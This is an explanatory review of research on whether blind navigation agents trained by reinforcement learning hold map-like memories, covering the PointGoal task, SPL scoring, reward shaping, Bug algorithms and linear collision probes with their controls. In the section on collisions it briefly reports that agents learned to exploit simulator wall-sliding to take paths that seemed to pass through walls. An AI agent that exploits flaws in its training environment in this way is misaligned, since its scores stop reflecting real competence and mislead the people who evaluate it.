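# Map-like memories in navigation agents trained by reinforcement learning

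## The navigation task, the agent's memory and what counts as a map

A navigation agent is a neural network that receives observations of its surroundings and chooses movements, one step at a time, to reach a goal. Earlier robots mostly relied on explicit maps. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two older lines of work. Motion planning computes a collision-free path through a geometric model of the environment, and simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) builds such a model from sensor readings while tracking the robot's position in it. Around 2020, researchers began to report networks that have no mapping component but almost always find their way through buildings not used in their training.

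Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, asked whether such networks learn to hold a map of a building in memory after all, even when they are rewarded only for reaching goals. This is hard to tell because much competent navigation needs no map, and because researchers who study animal behaviour have never agreed on what "map" means.

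### Reward, observation and memory

The agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The agent is never shown the right move. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent has observed into a probability for each available action. In *A taxonomy of spatial navigation in mammals*, a review of computational models, Vijayabaskaran, Zeng and colleagues (2025) distinguish model-based methods, in which the agent builds an internal model of its environment for planning, from model-free methods, which learn what to do directly from experience. The agents of Wijmans and colleagues are model-free, so any map inside one was learned during training rather than built in by a designer.

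A single observation seldom settles what to do next. Two corridors can look alike, and an agent without a camera has no means of distinguishing a wall two metres ahead from open floor. Such a problem is partially observable: the right action depends on facts that the current observation leaves out, though earlier observations may have supplied them. The usual remedy is memory. A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its recurrent memory, from each step to the next:

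$$h_t = f(o_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the memory from the previous step, and $f$ is the function that the network's weights define.

Suppose a toy agent only tries to move forward along a corridor, 0.25 m at a time, and observes the distance it has just covered. A programmer could write $f$ by hand so that the memory holds two entries, the distance covered so far and the position of any obstacle.

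- At the first step the observation is 0.25, and $h_1$ holds a distance of 0.25 m and no obstacle.
- At the second the observation is 0.25 again, and $h_2$ holds 0.50 m and still no obstacle.
- At the third the observation is 0, because something has stopped the agent, and $h_3$ holds 0.50 m and an obstacle just beyond that point.

The third observation is zero, which doesn't show where the obstacle is. The obstacle's position comes from the two earlier observations, which affect $h_3$ only through $h_2$. Adding up one's own movements like this is called path integration, and many animals do it too. In a trained network, training sets the weights of $f$, rather than a person writing it. The entries of $h_t$ have no labels, so finding out what they encode takes an experiment. Wijmans and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network whose memory consists of two vectors, $h_t$ and $c_t$.

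An agent can therefore hold the layout of a building in its weights or in its recurrent memory. Training can store one particular building's layout in the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. The recurrent memory starts empty at each episode, or attempt at the task, and the agent can use it to gather the layout of a building it had not entered before that episode.

Wijmans and colleagues trained "blind" agents, which sense only their own movement. They used three buildings, but trained each agent in only one, with coordinates fixed to that building. The agents learned almost perfect shortest paths there and reached every goal, but they reached none in a new building. With fixed coordinates, position and goal already determine the best move in a given building, so the problem is no longer partially observable and the weights can store those moves.

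In the main experiments, the origin of the coordinates is the agent's starting point, and every test takes place in a building not used in training. The weights can still hold general regularities of houses, such as that a corridor has two parallel walls, but anything in the memory that is specific to the test building must have been acquired during the episode. For the same reason, Anderson and colleagues asked researchers to report how much exposure an agent has had to the place where they test it. At the time, this exposure ranged from none, to a recorded tour or a limited amount of exploration, to days or weeks of training in the test scene itself. An agent trained for that long in the test scene may navigate it very well without having remembered anything since the episode began.

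### The task and its scores

Much of the evidence comes from PointGoal navigation. The agent starts in an unfamiliar building and must reach a point given as coordinates relative to its starting position, such as 5 m ahead and 2 m to the left. This would be trivial in an empty space, but walls make it difficult because they often block the straight line to the goal.

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal. Anderson and colleagues recommended that an agent have a special action to declare itself finished, and that an episode without it count as a failure, however near the agent came, because an agent might otherwise succeed by crossing the goal by chance. They also recommended measuring nearness along the shortest walkable path, so that a point on the far side of a wall does not count as close. Papers differ on how close is close enough,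 so their success rates are only roughly comparable. Anderson and colleagues proposed twice the agent's body width. Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, allowed 0.36 m, and Wijmans and colleagues allowed 0.2 m, a single body width.

Anderson and colleagues also introduced the standard measure of efficiency, success weighted by path length, or SPL. Each episode receives a score,

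$$\text{score} = S \times \frac{\ell}{\max(p,\,\ell)}$$

and SPL is the average of these scores over all the test episodes. Here $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $p$ is the length of the path the agent took. If the shortest path is 10 m and the agent succeeds after walking 16 m, the episode scores 10/16, or 0.625. Had the agent walked the same 16 m and stopped in the wrong place, it would score 0. The maximum in the denominator keeps the score from exceeding 1 when an agent stops slightly short of the goal and so walks a little less than the full shortest path.

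In their appendix, Wijmans and colleagues give the formula with a minimum instead of a maximum, which must be a slip. With a minimum, the 16 m walk would score 10/10, as would a successful detour of any length, and SPL would hardly differ from the success rate. But they report a success rate of 95.1% and an SPL of 62.9%, which only the standard formula could produce.

An SPL of 0.5 can mean that half the episodes succeeded along perfect paths or that all of them succeeded along paths twice as long as necessary, so it helps to read SPL alongside the success rate. SPL also ignores time. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that an agent can pause or turn on the spot as often as it likes without lowering its score. *StopWatch* (2026), which deals with object search, notes that the shortest path is an unfair standard for an agent that doesn't yet know where the goal is. In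 PointGoal navigation the agent knows the goal's coordinates, but it has no floor plan from which to work out the shortest path. A blind agent in a new environment has to find walls by running into them, which will lower its SPL however good its memory is.

### Looking inside the memory

These scores don't measure what the agent's memory contains, so researchers train a decoder, or probe, a separate model that predicts some fact from the memory while the agent's weights stay frozen. The fact can be simple, such as whether the last move failed, or detailed, such as an occupancy map, a top-down grid that marks each cell as free or blocked. Researchers usually score a decoded region by intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true region divided by the total area the two cover.

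A decoder can do well for reasons that have little to do with what the agent learned, because houses resemble one another and even a network with random weights keeps traces of its inputs in its memory. In the untrained-network control, the experimenter moves a network with random weights along the trained agent's path and makes the same measurement on its memory. Only the difference between the two results can be attributed to training, and even a large difference doesn't show that the agent uses what the decoder found.

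### Competing definitions of a map

The psychologist Edward Tolman coined the term "cognitive map" in 1948, based on experiments with rats in mazes. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, describes Tolman's cognitive map as a representation of the routes, paths and relationships in an environment that an animal uses to decide where to move. The behavioural sign of such a map was the novel shortcut, a direct route between two points that the animal had never travelled before.

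O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), summarizing their book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, found this notion loose and ill-defined, and replaced it with a stricter one. Their map is a set of place representations connected by rules that represent the distances and directions between them. An animal with such a map can locate itself and things such as food, and travel from one place to another by any available route. They also located the map in the hippocampus, where certain neurons fire only when a rat is in a certain spot. O'Keefe (1994), in *Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality*, added that animals build their maps out of curiosity, before any need arises, and that the map is independent of the animal's current goals. Agents rewarded only for reaching a goal fit this description poorly, because they get no reward for learning about a side room for its own sake.

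The psychologist Charles Gallistel is at the other extreme. As Bennett reads him, he counts any representation of space in an animal's brain as a cognitive map. By that standard, the toy agent in the corridor has one. Bennett concluded that the term had become useless and that biologists should stop using it.

Machine learning papers also use "cognitive map" in different senses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the term to a grid that decoders reconstruct from a language model's activations. On an 11 × 11 grid, a non-linear decoder identified 75.7% of the cells and a linear one 39.1%. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports memory and spatial encoding in model-free agents but says they do not yet use structured maps, because a cognitive map should also support looking back, planning ahead and flexible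 decisions. The papers differ over the meaning of the term at least as much as over their agents.

Wijmans and colleagues chose a working definition between the extremes, in which a map is a spatial representation of the environment that enables intelligent navigation behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They acknowledge that their agents do not meet O'Keefe and Nadel's standard, which requires an animal to reach a goal from any starting point without being given its location, because a sensor gives the blind agent its position at every step. They also do not claim to have found the mechanism that stores the information. Theirs is the most useful definition available for neural networks, since it does not require a hippocampus or count every stored coordinate as a map. However, it relies heavily on shortcuts as evidence of a map, and shortcuts have misled people before.

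### Maps, routes and rules

The simplest alternative to a map is a reactive rule. In the insect-inspired "Bug" algorithms, a robot heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall around to the other side. It keeps no record of the building. Wijmans and colleagues tested a version whose only help was an oracle that chose the better direction, left or right, at each wall. It reached every goal, with an SPL of 46%, so a high success rate is not evidence of a map.

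O'Keefe and Nadel describe a remembered route as a series of guidances ("go to the light") and orientations ("turn right 90° at the corner"). These lead from one place to another only if followed in the right order, and a missing cue can make the route unusable. Vijayabaskaran and colleagues place topological graphs between routes and metric maps. Like a subway plan, a topological graph records which places connect, but not their exact distances and angles. They argue that to identify which kind of knowledge an agent is using, researchers should change the task and see what still works.

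| Change to the task | Wall-following | Remembered route | Topological graph | Metric map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New starting point | Works as before | Fails until the agent comes upon the route | Works from any known place | Works anywhere on the map |
| Usual path blocked | Follows the edge of the obstacle | Agent must backtrack | Another known path | A detour, over new ground if necessary |
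| Shorter way through unvisited ground | Found only by chance | Missed | Missed, unless the graph also stores distances and angles | Taken |
| Second trip in the same building | No better than the first | Repeats the first, detours included | Leaves out loops | Leaves out loops and cuts corners |

Changing the environment can reveal that an agent has solved a task in an unexpected way. Vijayabaskaran and colleagues cite an agent trained to approach a red cylinder, which could learn to do so using distant cues and the lighting. The agent appeared to be aiming at the cylinder until the experimenters removed those features.

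The third row of the table is the classic test, and Bennett lists three ways for an animal to pass it without a map. The animal may have taken the shortcut before, unobserved. It may be using path integration. Or it may recognise a familiar landmark from an unfamiliar angle and walk towards it. In 1973 the primatologist Emil Menzel carried chimpanzees around an enclosure they knew while hiding food. Once released, they took shorter routes to the food than the one he had taken. Many authors cite this as proof of a map, but Bennett replied that the chimpanzees may just have headed for landmarks near the food. No study that Bennett reviewed, on insects, birds, rodents, primates or humans, had excluded all three explanations.

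An agent can take a shortcut without a map if it has taken the route before, recognises a landmark from afar, or uses path integration. Testing a blind agent in a simulator can rule out the first two explanations, because the simulator can log every step and the agent cannot see landmarks. It does not rule out path integration. The agent's inputs include its own position and the goal's coordinates, so it can find the straight line to the goal at any moment without remembering the building. Vijayabaskaran and colleagues count movement along such a line as a simple form of shortcut-taking that requires no map. Cutting across an open room is therefore weak evidence that a blind agent has one. It would be much stronger evidence if the agent left the straight line early enough to avoid a wall it had met only earlier in the episode, but walked into that wall after an experimenter erased its memory.

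## How an agent without sight learns to reach a goal

Wijmans and colleagues built their blind agent from general-purpose parts and trained it in Habitat, a simulator that runs on 3D scans of real buildings. The agent's body is a cylinder 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m tall. At each step it can move forward 0.25 m, turn 10° left, turn 10° right, or stop, which ends the episode. It has 2,000 steps to reach the goal and stop there.

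### What the network receives

At every step the network has five inputs:

- the goal's coordinates, measured from the agent's starting point
- the agent's current position, in the same coordinates
- its heading relative to the direction it faced at the start
- its previous action
- a near-goal signal, which is the straight-line distance to the goal, capped at 0.5 m

There is no image and no touch sensor, and the network never receives the reward as an input.

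The network receives the same goal coordinates throughout the episode, so to find the goal's current direction it must subtract the agent's position from the goal's and correct for the agent's heading. Suppose the goal is 5 m ahead of the start and 2 m to the left. After 12 forward moves across open floor and then nine left turns, the agent is 3 m ahead of the start and facing left. The goal is now 2 m in front of it and 2 m to its right, but the input still gives 5 m ahead and 2 m left. An earlier blind agent, trained in *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), had an easier task because the simulator had already converted the goal's coordinates to the agent's current viewpoint.

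The near-goal signal adds no information, since the network could compute it from the goal and the agent's position. Wijmans and colleagues included it because the agent didn't learn to stop reliably without it. The signal is constant beyond half a metre from the goal, so it can't guide the agent from farther away.

A small layer turns each input into 32 numbers, and the resulting 160 numbers enter an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each LSTM layer carries two vectors from step to step, so the recurrent memory holds 3 × 2 × 512 = 3,072 numbers. A final layer converts the LSTM's output into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward, which only the training algorithm uses. No part of the network is arranged as a grid or in any other spatial layout.

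Wijmans and colleagues describe the agent as sensing only egomotion, the change in its position and heading from one step to the next. However, the simulator adds up these changes without error before they reach the network. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn path integration, whereas the blind mole rat, which inspired its design, has to keep track of its own position.

The position input helps the agent a great deal. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) explain in *Habitat* that an agent that walks into a wall in the simulator can slide along it, so a forward move may leave it somewhere other than 0.25 m ahead. An agent that only counted its own moves would lose its place at the first such collision, even with perfectly accurate motors. The position input corrects for this at every step. Agents that have to track their own position face a much harder problem, which a later section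 covers.

### Two billion steps of practice

The agent trained in scans of 411 buildings from the Gibson dataset and 72 from the Matterport3D dataset. Training took about 2 billion steps.

The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent acts for a while, and the algorithm then compares how well things went after each action with how well the network had expected them to go. The difference is the action's advantage, $A_t$. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. PPO limits how far a single batch of experience can push the policy, by maximizing

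$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. If the agent moved forward with probability 0.5 and this turned out well, the objective stops rewarding any increase once the probability reaches 0.6.

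DD-PPO, the version Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues developed, spreads this work over many processors. For the blind agent, each of 16 processors ran 16 copies of the agent in different buildings for up to 256 steps. The processors then averaged their proposed changes to the weights, which kept every copy identical, and started the next round. A full round has 65,536 steps, so 2 billion steps take roughly 30,000 rounds.

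### What the reward gives away

The reward at each step was

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 2.5 \times \text{Success} & \text{if the agent stops} \\ d_t - d_{t+1} - 0.001 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here Success is 1 if the agent stops within 0.2 m of the goal and 0 otherwise, and $d_t$ is the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal before the action. The reward is 0.249 for a forward move straight along that path, −0.001 for a turn or a move that a wall blocks completely, and −0.251 for a step directly back the way the agent came.

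The progress terms reward arriving more than they reward a short route. The agent regains any ground it loses on a detour, so over a successful episode these terms add up to roughly the initial distance to the goal, whichever way the agent went. The penalty per step is small, and a detour of 100 steps reduces the total reward by only 0.1. Most of the incentive to arrive quickly comes from discounting, which multiplies a future reward by 0.99 for every step of delay. A reward 100 steps away therefore counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value.

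This is a shaped reward, and computing it requires the floor plan. Suppose the agent stands at a wall with the goal behind it, and the only door is some way to the left. Walking left earns a positive reward because it shortens the walkable path, even though it takes the agent farther from the goal in a straight line. Walking right earns a negative reward. At every step of training, the reward therefore indicates which way around each obstacle is shorter.

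Wijmans and colleagues stress that their training includes no map supervision and no auxiliary task, "nothing other than a reward for making progress towards a goal." That is accurate, but the simulator measures this progress on a map that the agent lacks. Information from the map can affect only the agent's weights. It can't enter the recurrent memory directly, since the reward is not an input, and the agent gets no reward during testing. The experiment doesn't show whether a sparse reward, given only at the goal, would have produced the same kind of agent.

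### Results in unfamiliar buildings

The test used 1,008 episodes that Savva and colleagues had created for their own experiments, 56 in each of 18 Matterport3D buildings that the agent had never entered. The shortest path to the goal averages 13.2 m and is at most about 30 m. Savva and colleagues discarded most candidate episodes in which this path was nearly straight, because such episodes inflate every score. A scripted agent that only turned towards the goal and walked succeeded 12% of the time.

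Wijmans and colleagues compared their blind agent with a sighted one, using a result from *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)* (Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2021). The sighted agent had a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view, as well as the position sensor.

| Navigator | Success rate | SPL | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to the goal and walk | 12% | 12% | Savva and colleagues |
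| Earlier blind agent, 75 million training steps | 35% | 25% | Savva and colleagues |
| Bug algorithm with an oracle | 100% | 46% | Wijmans and colleagues |
| Blind agent, about 2 billion training steps | 95.1% | 62.9% | Wijmans and colleagues |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94% | 83% | Ramakrishnan and colleagues |

In Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023), Erik Wijmans, the study's lead author, recalls finding the results hard to believe and suspecting at first that the team had made a mistake in the experimental design.

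The blind agent reaches the goal about as often as the one with a depth camera, but it walks farther. Since a failed episode scores zero, dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes. This is about 66% for the blind agent and 88% for the sighted one. The comparison is loose, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained the sighted agent in 800 buildings from a different dataset. With a colour camera instead, their agent's SPL was 71%, only eight points above the blind agent's.

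The improvement on the earlier blind agent has several possible causes. Wijmans and colleagues trained for far longer, in more buildings and with a different recurrent network. They also allowed 2,000 steps per episode, up from 500 in Savva and colleagues' work. An agent that finds walls by bumping into them uses many steps, so the longer limit probably accounts for some of the gain.

The blind agent of Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues did much worse on long trips than its average score suggests. On an easier set of Gibson buildings, its average SPL was 72.9% and its success rate was 97.3%. On trips of 20 to 25 m, however, its SPL was about 30%, against 95% for an agent with a depth camera. The researchers concluded that short trips mostly require turning towards the goal and walking straight, and that the regular layout of houses partly explains why agents do so well on short trips.

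### Comparison with a Bug algorithm

The Bug algorithms are a natural comparison for the blind agent because they were designed for a robot that has almost as little information. In *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987) gave their robot its own coordinates, the target's coordinates, a sensor that detects contact with an obstacle, and enough memory for only a few numbers. The two basic versions differ in what the robot does after it hits an obstacle.

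- In Bug1, the robot walks all the way round the obstacle, noting the point nearest the target. It returns to that point by the shorter way and sets off for the target again.
- In Bug2, the robot follows the edge of the obstacle until it meets the straight line from start to target at a point closer to the target than where it hit. It then continues along that line.

Both versions are certain to reach the target if it can be reached, though the path may be long. If $D$ is the straight-line distance from start to target and $p_i$ is the perimeter of obstacle $i$, the length $P$ of a Bug1 path satisfies

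$$P \le D + 1.5 \sum_i p_i$$

where the sum covers the obstacles that lie at least partly within a distance $D$ of the target. Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that no algorithm with this information can do much better in the worst case. For any such algorithm, someone could arrange obstacles that force it to walk at least $D + \sum_i p_i$, less an arbitrarily small amount. But nobody designs houses to defeat a robot, and this gives learning an opening. An agent that has practised in 483 buildings can pick up which way round an obstacle usually works and where doors tend to be.

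A Bug robot has no basis for choosing between left and right when it hits an obstacle, so Lumelsky and Stepanov had it always turn left. Wijmans and colleagues gave the robot an oracle to guide this choice, but their blind agent's SPL was still 17 points higher. The agent had neither an oracle nor the contact sensing that Bug algorithms depend on. In the textbook section *Planning in Unknown Continuous Environments*, LaValle (2020) gives the robot a short-range sensor that detects the exact shape of the boundary it is touching, which is just enough to follow walls.

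The result shows that the agent has learned a better strategy than this Bug algorithm, but it is weak evidence of a map. Even with the oracle, the robot has to walk into each wall before it turns, and then follow that wall. The agent could do better than the robot by remembering the building or by using general knowledge of houses stored in its weights, and SPL doesn't distinguish between the two.

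### Why the agent follows walls

The blind agent does better than the Bug robot but, like it, follows walls, spending most of a typical episode close to one. This looks odd at first, since discounting favours a quick arrival and following a wall often makes the route longer. Savva and colleagues had already seen the same habit in their blind agents, which collided with obstacles far more often than agents with depth cameras.

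Wijmans and colleagues attribute the agent's habit of following walls to two conditions. The agent can detect an obstacle only by bumping into it, and it doesn't know the building. The second condition holds even in the training buildings, because the origin of the coordinates moves with every new starting point and the agent can't look around to see where it is. Following a wall is sensible under these conditions, because the wall the agent has just touched is one of the few things it can locate, and a Bug robot makes sure it gets past an obstacle by following the obstacle's edge.

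The three agents that were each trained in a single building with fixed coordinates provide a test of this explanation. They were also blind and had the same network and training procedure. One learned in a Gibson building and two in Matterport3D buildings. Their average SPL during training was 99%, and they took direct paths instead of following walls. Blindness alone therefore doesn't produce wall-following, because an agent that can store the building in its weights doesn't need to follow walls to find its way.

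The control changed both the number of buildings and the coordinate system, so it can't show which mattered more. An agent trained in one building with coordinates that reset each episode would be an informative intermediate case. It could learn the floor plan but would have to work out from its collisions where in the building it had started.

Wall-following also requires the agent to detect when it has hit a wall, but none of its five inputs signals a collision. The agent can only infer one when its position has changed less than it should have, so the network must remember the agent's position from one step earlier.

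## Detecting collisions that no sensor reports

Suppose the blind agent is 3 m ahead of its starting point, facing straight ahead, and tries to step forward. On open floor, its next position reading would be 3.25 m. If a wall stops it completely, the reading is still 3 m. The agent would get the same reading after a turn, so the reading alone doesn't reveal the collision. To detect it, the network must combine the reading with its last action, a forward move, and its remembered position, also 3 m.

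Collisions are harder to recognise if the agent slides along walls. If it is touching a wall at 60° to its heading and tries to move 0.25 m forward, the simulator moves it about 0.25 × cos 60° = 0.125 m along the wall, leaving it 0.06 m farther ahead and 0.11 m to one side. If the wall is at only 10° to its heading, the agent moves 0.246 m, just 4 mm less than the full step. The clearer sign of a collision is then a sideways drift of about 4 cm, which the network can detect only by comparing the direction of travel with the heading.

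Wijmans and colleagues don't say whether their agent could slide. Habitat allows sliding by default, but according to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), researchers commonly turn it off. The reason, according to *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), is that agents learned to exploit sliding to take paths that seemed to pass through walls, which a real robot could not do.

Habitat counts an action as a collision if the agent moves a shorter distance than the action specifies, so a turn on the spot never counts. This definition is in Meta's *object_controls.py*, part of the simulator's source code. Other definitions give different counts. For example, one test examined in *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) misses a collision whenever the agent still slides.

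### The collision probe

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the agent's memory contains this information by training a linear probe, in this case a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{collision}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot m + b)}}$$

The probe predicts a collision when $w \cdot m + b$ is above zero. Here $m$ is the list of 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory just after a step, $w$ holds one weight for each of them, and $b$ is a constant. Training the probe changes only $w$ and $b$.

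To collect training data for the probe, the researchers ran the agent through episodes in the buildings it had trained in. They collected 10 million samples, each pairing a memory with a label for whether the last action had caused a collision, and kept 1 million at random. They rescaled each of the memory's 3,072 entries to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On 20,000 samples from held-out buildings, the probe was right 98% of the time.

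The probe is linear, so it could not reliably detect collisions if it were given the agent's last two positions instead of its memory. A free forward step moves the agent 0.25 m in whichever direction it faces, so the end points of many such steps, plotted from a common origin, form a circle. A completely blocked step stays at the centre, and no straight line separates the centre of a circle from all the points around it. Adding the heading as another input would not solve this, because the probe would have to multiply the heading's sine and cosine by the displacement, and it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. The network must therefore have done some of the non-linear computation before the probe reads its memory.

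### Ten numbers and four clusters

Wijmans and colleagues then looked for the part of the memory that carries this information. They retrained the probe with an L1 penalty, which means minimizing

$$L(w, b) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $L$ is the probe's prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every weight now has a cost proportional to its size. A weight moves away from zero only if this reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds, and most of the 3,072 entries contribute too little for that. A penalty on the squared weights would not have this effect, because a very small weight would cost almost nothing.

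The researchers tried penalties from 0 to 1,000, ranked the entries by the size of their weights and looked for the smallest set that kept 99% of the classifier's accuracy. Ten entries were enough for 96% accuracy. Ranking by weight is reasonable because the entries had been rescaled; otherwise an entry could get a large weight just to make up for its small values.

The experiment supports the claim that ten memory entries are enough for a probe to detect collisions. Wijmans and colleagues go further, calling these entries collision-detection neurons and describing them as the subspace the agent uses for collisions. But when several entries carry the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, so the rest of the memory may hold many copies of that information. A large weight in the probe also doesn't mean that the agent relies on the entry. *Decodability is Not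 Causality* (2026) reports that altering some features changes a probe's output but not the model's behaviour.

To see how the ten numbers vary together, the researchers used t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that those close together in the original space stay close. The points formed four clusters: one of collisions, one of forward moves without a collision, and two of turns.

The turning clusters are less surprising, because the previous action is an input and the network can distinguish a turn from a forward move without remembering anything. Recognising turns also helps the probe, since turns never cause collisions. Only the separation between blocked and free forward moves requires the network to have remembered its previous position.

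### How good is 98%?

Wijmans and colleagues compare the 98% with the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. But a probe that always answered "no collision" would score well above 50% if collisions were rare. The paper doesn't give the collision rate or mention balancing the two classes, although the researchers corrected for unequal classes when they trained their map decoder. They drew the samples at random, so collisions are probably about as common in the test set as in the agent's ordinary walking.

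The table shows how much depends on the missing number. The last column assumes the worst case, that every probe error is a missed collision.

| Share of steps that are collisions | Accuracy of always answering "no collision" | Collisions that a 98% accurate probe could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% |
| 5% | 95% | 40% |
| 2% | 98% | All |

Other figures in the paper only slightly narrow the range of possible collision rates. The agent travels 89.1 m in 1,000 steps on average, the equivalent of 356 full forward moves, so these can make up at most about 36% of its steps. The rest were turns, blocked moves and partly blocked moves. Turns probably account for many of them, since a quarter turn takes nine steps. A collision rate as low as 2% seems unlikely for an agent that finds walls by bumping into them and then stays close to them. At a rate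 of 10% or 20%, the probe would still be clearly better than the constant answer, but by 18 points at most instead of 48. Leaving out the turns and reporting accuracy separately for blocked and free forward moves would be more informative.

The paper also doesn't report an untrained-network control for this probe, although Wijmans and colleagues ran one for their map decoder and memory transplants. An LSTM with random weights also combines its inputs non-linearly, so its memory could retain some information about collisions by accident. It would probably retain much less than the trained agent, because a quarter of a metre is a small difference between positions that can be many metres from the start. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the 98% is due to training.

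Even a perfect score on this probe would show only that the agent has learned to detect its latest collision, which requires only one step of memory. The Bug robots detect collisions with a contact sensor and have no map. An agent with a map would also have to remember where it hit a wall long after moving on, which this probe doesn't test. The result does support the proposed explanation of wall-following, since the agent can tell when it has bumped into a wall.

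### Present, easy to read, or used

The same limits apply to every probe. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the memory, and a successful linear probe shows that it is present in a simple form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats these as separate findings and adds that researchers need to consider how complex a decoder the information requires. No probe can establish whether the network uses the information.

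The presence of collision information in an agent's memory shows little by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a representation preserves everything in its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A large non-linear network could detect collisions from the agent's last two observations without revealing anything about the agent.

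Hewitt and Liang's remedy was the control task, which they developed for language models. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. Nothing about language helps with the random labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested a linear probe and one with a hidden layer on ELMo, a language model built from two LSTM layers that read in both directions. They also tested the probes on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors.

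| Network | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The larger probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but over 21 on the control, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely affected its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe, did not reliably help.

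The untrained LSTM is the most relevant case for navigation agents. It came within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer on the real task because it passed on each word's identity, which is often enough to guess the part of speech. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Unlike the untrained-network control, the control task measures how much the probe can memorise.

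*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why the untrained-network control is needed. A simple probe of a language model with random weights could still predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive or negative. The paper recommends treating random networks as a formal null hypothesis, and comparing the trained network with 20 of them is enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. For the collision probe, this would mean leading 20 untrained agents along the trained agent's paths and fitting a new probe to each.

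*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random labels are best solved by memorisation, which makes them quite unlike language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representation, which also accounts for the effort of learning the task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites an example from that work in which accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control, but the real labels took 85 kilobits to transmit and the control labels took 470.

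A navigation agent's memory has no vocabulary, so a control task for it needs a different design. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one that could be adapted. Its probes predict whether an internal state of a language model will help to solve a task, but whether a state helps also depends on its position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. For collisions, the previous action is the factor to control for. Shuffling the collision labels only among forward moves would keep turns free of collisions and show how much of the 98% comes from recognising the action.

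None of these controls shows that a network uses what a probe finds. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small transformer that predicts symbols produced by a process with three hidden states. A linear regression probe recovered the probabilities of the three states almost perfectly from the network's activations. But changing the activations along the probe's directions hardly affected the network's predictions.

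The reason lies in how regression chooses its weights. For each principal component of the activations (one of a set of uncorrelated directions), the weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the component's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on squared weights. With no penalty, a component that barely varies can receive an enormous weight, because the formula divides a small covariance by an even smaller variance. Emneby and colleagues added a penalty and chose its strength by how well changes along the probe's directions controlled the output. The probe's prediction error rose about fortyfold, but the error in controlling the output fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier value. Testing on new data would not have exposed the problem: on held-out sequences,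 the probe without a penalty still predicted about ten times better than the one with it.

The collision probe may have the same weakness. Wijmans and colleagues rescaled each entry of the memory but mention no penalty for the probe that scored 98%, and combinations of correlated entries can still vary very little after rescaling. This is only a possibility, because the theory covers regression on continuous quantities and not logistic probes. To settle it, researchers would need to change the agent's memory along the probe's direction and see whether the agent behaves as if it had hit a wall. A later section covers this kind of intervention.

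## Decoding floor plans from the agent's memory

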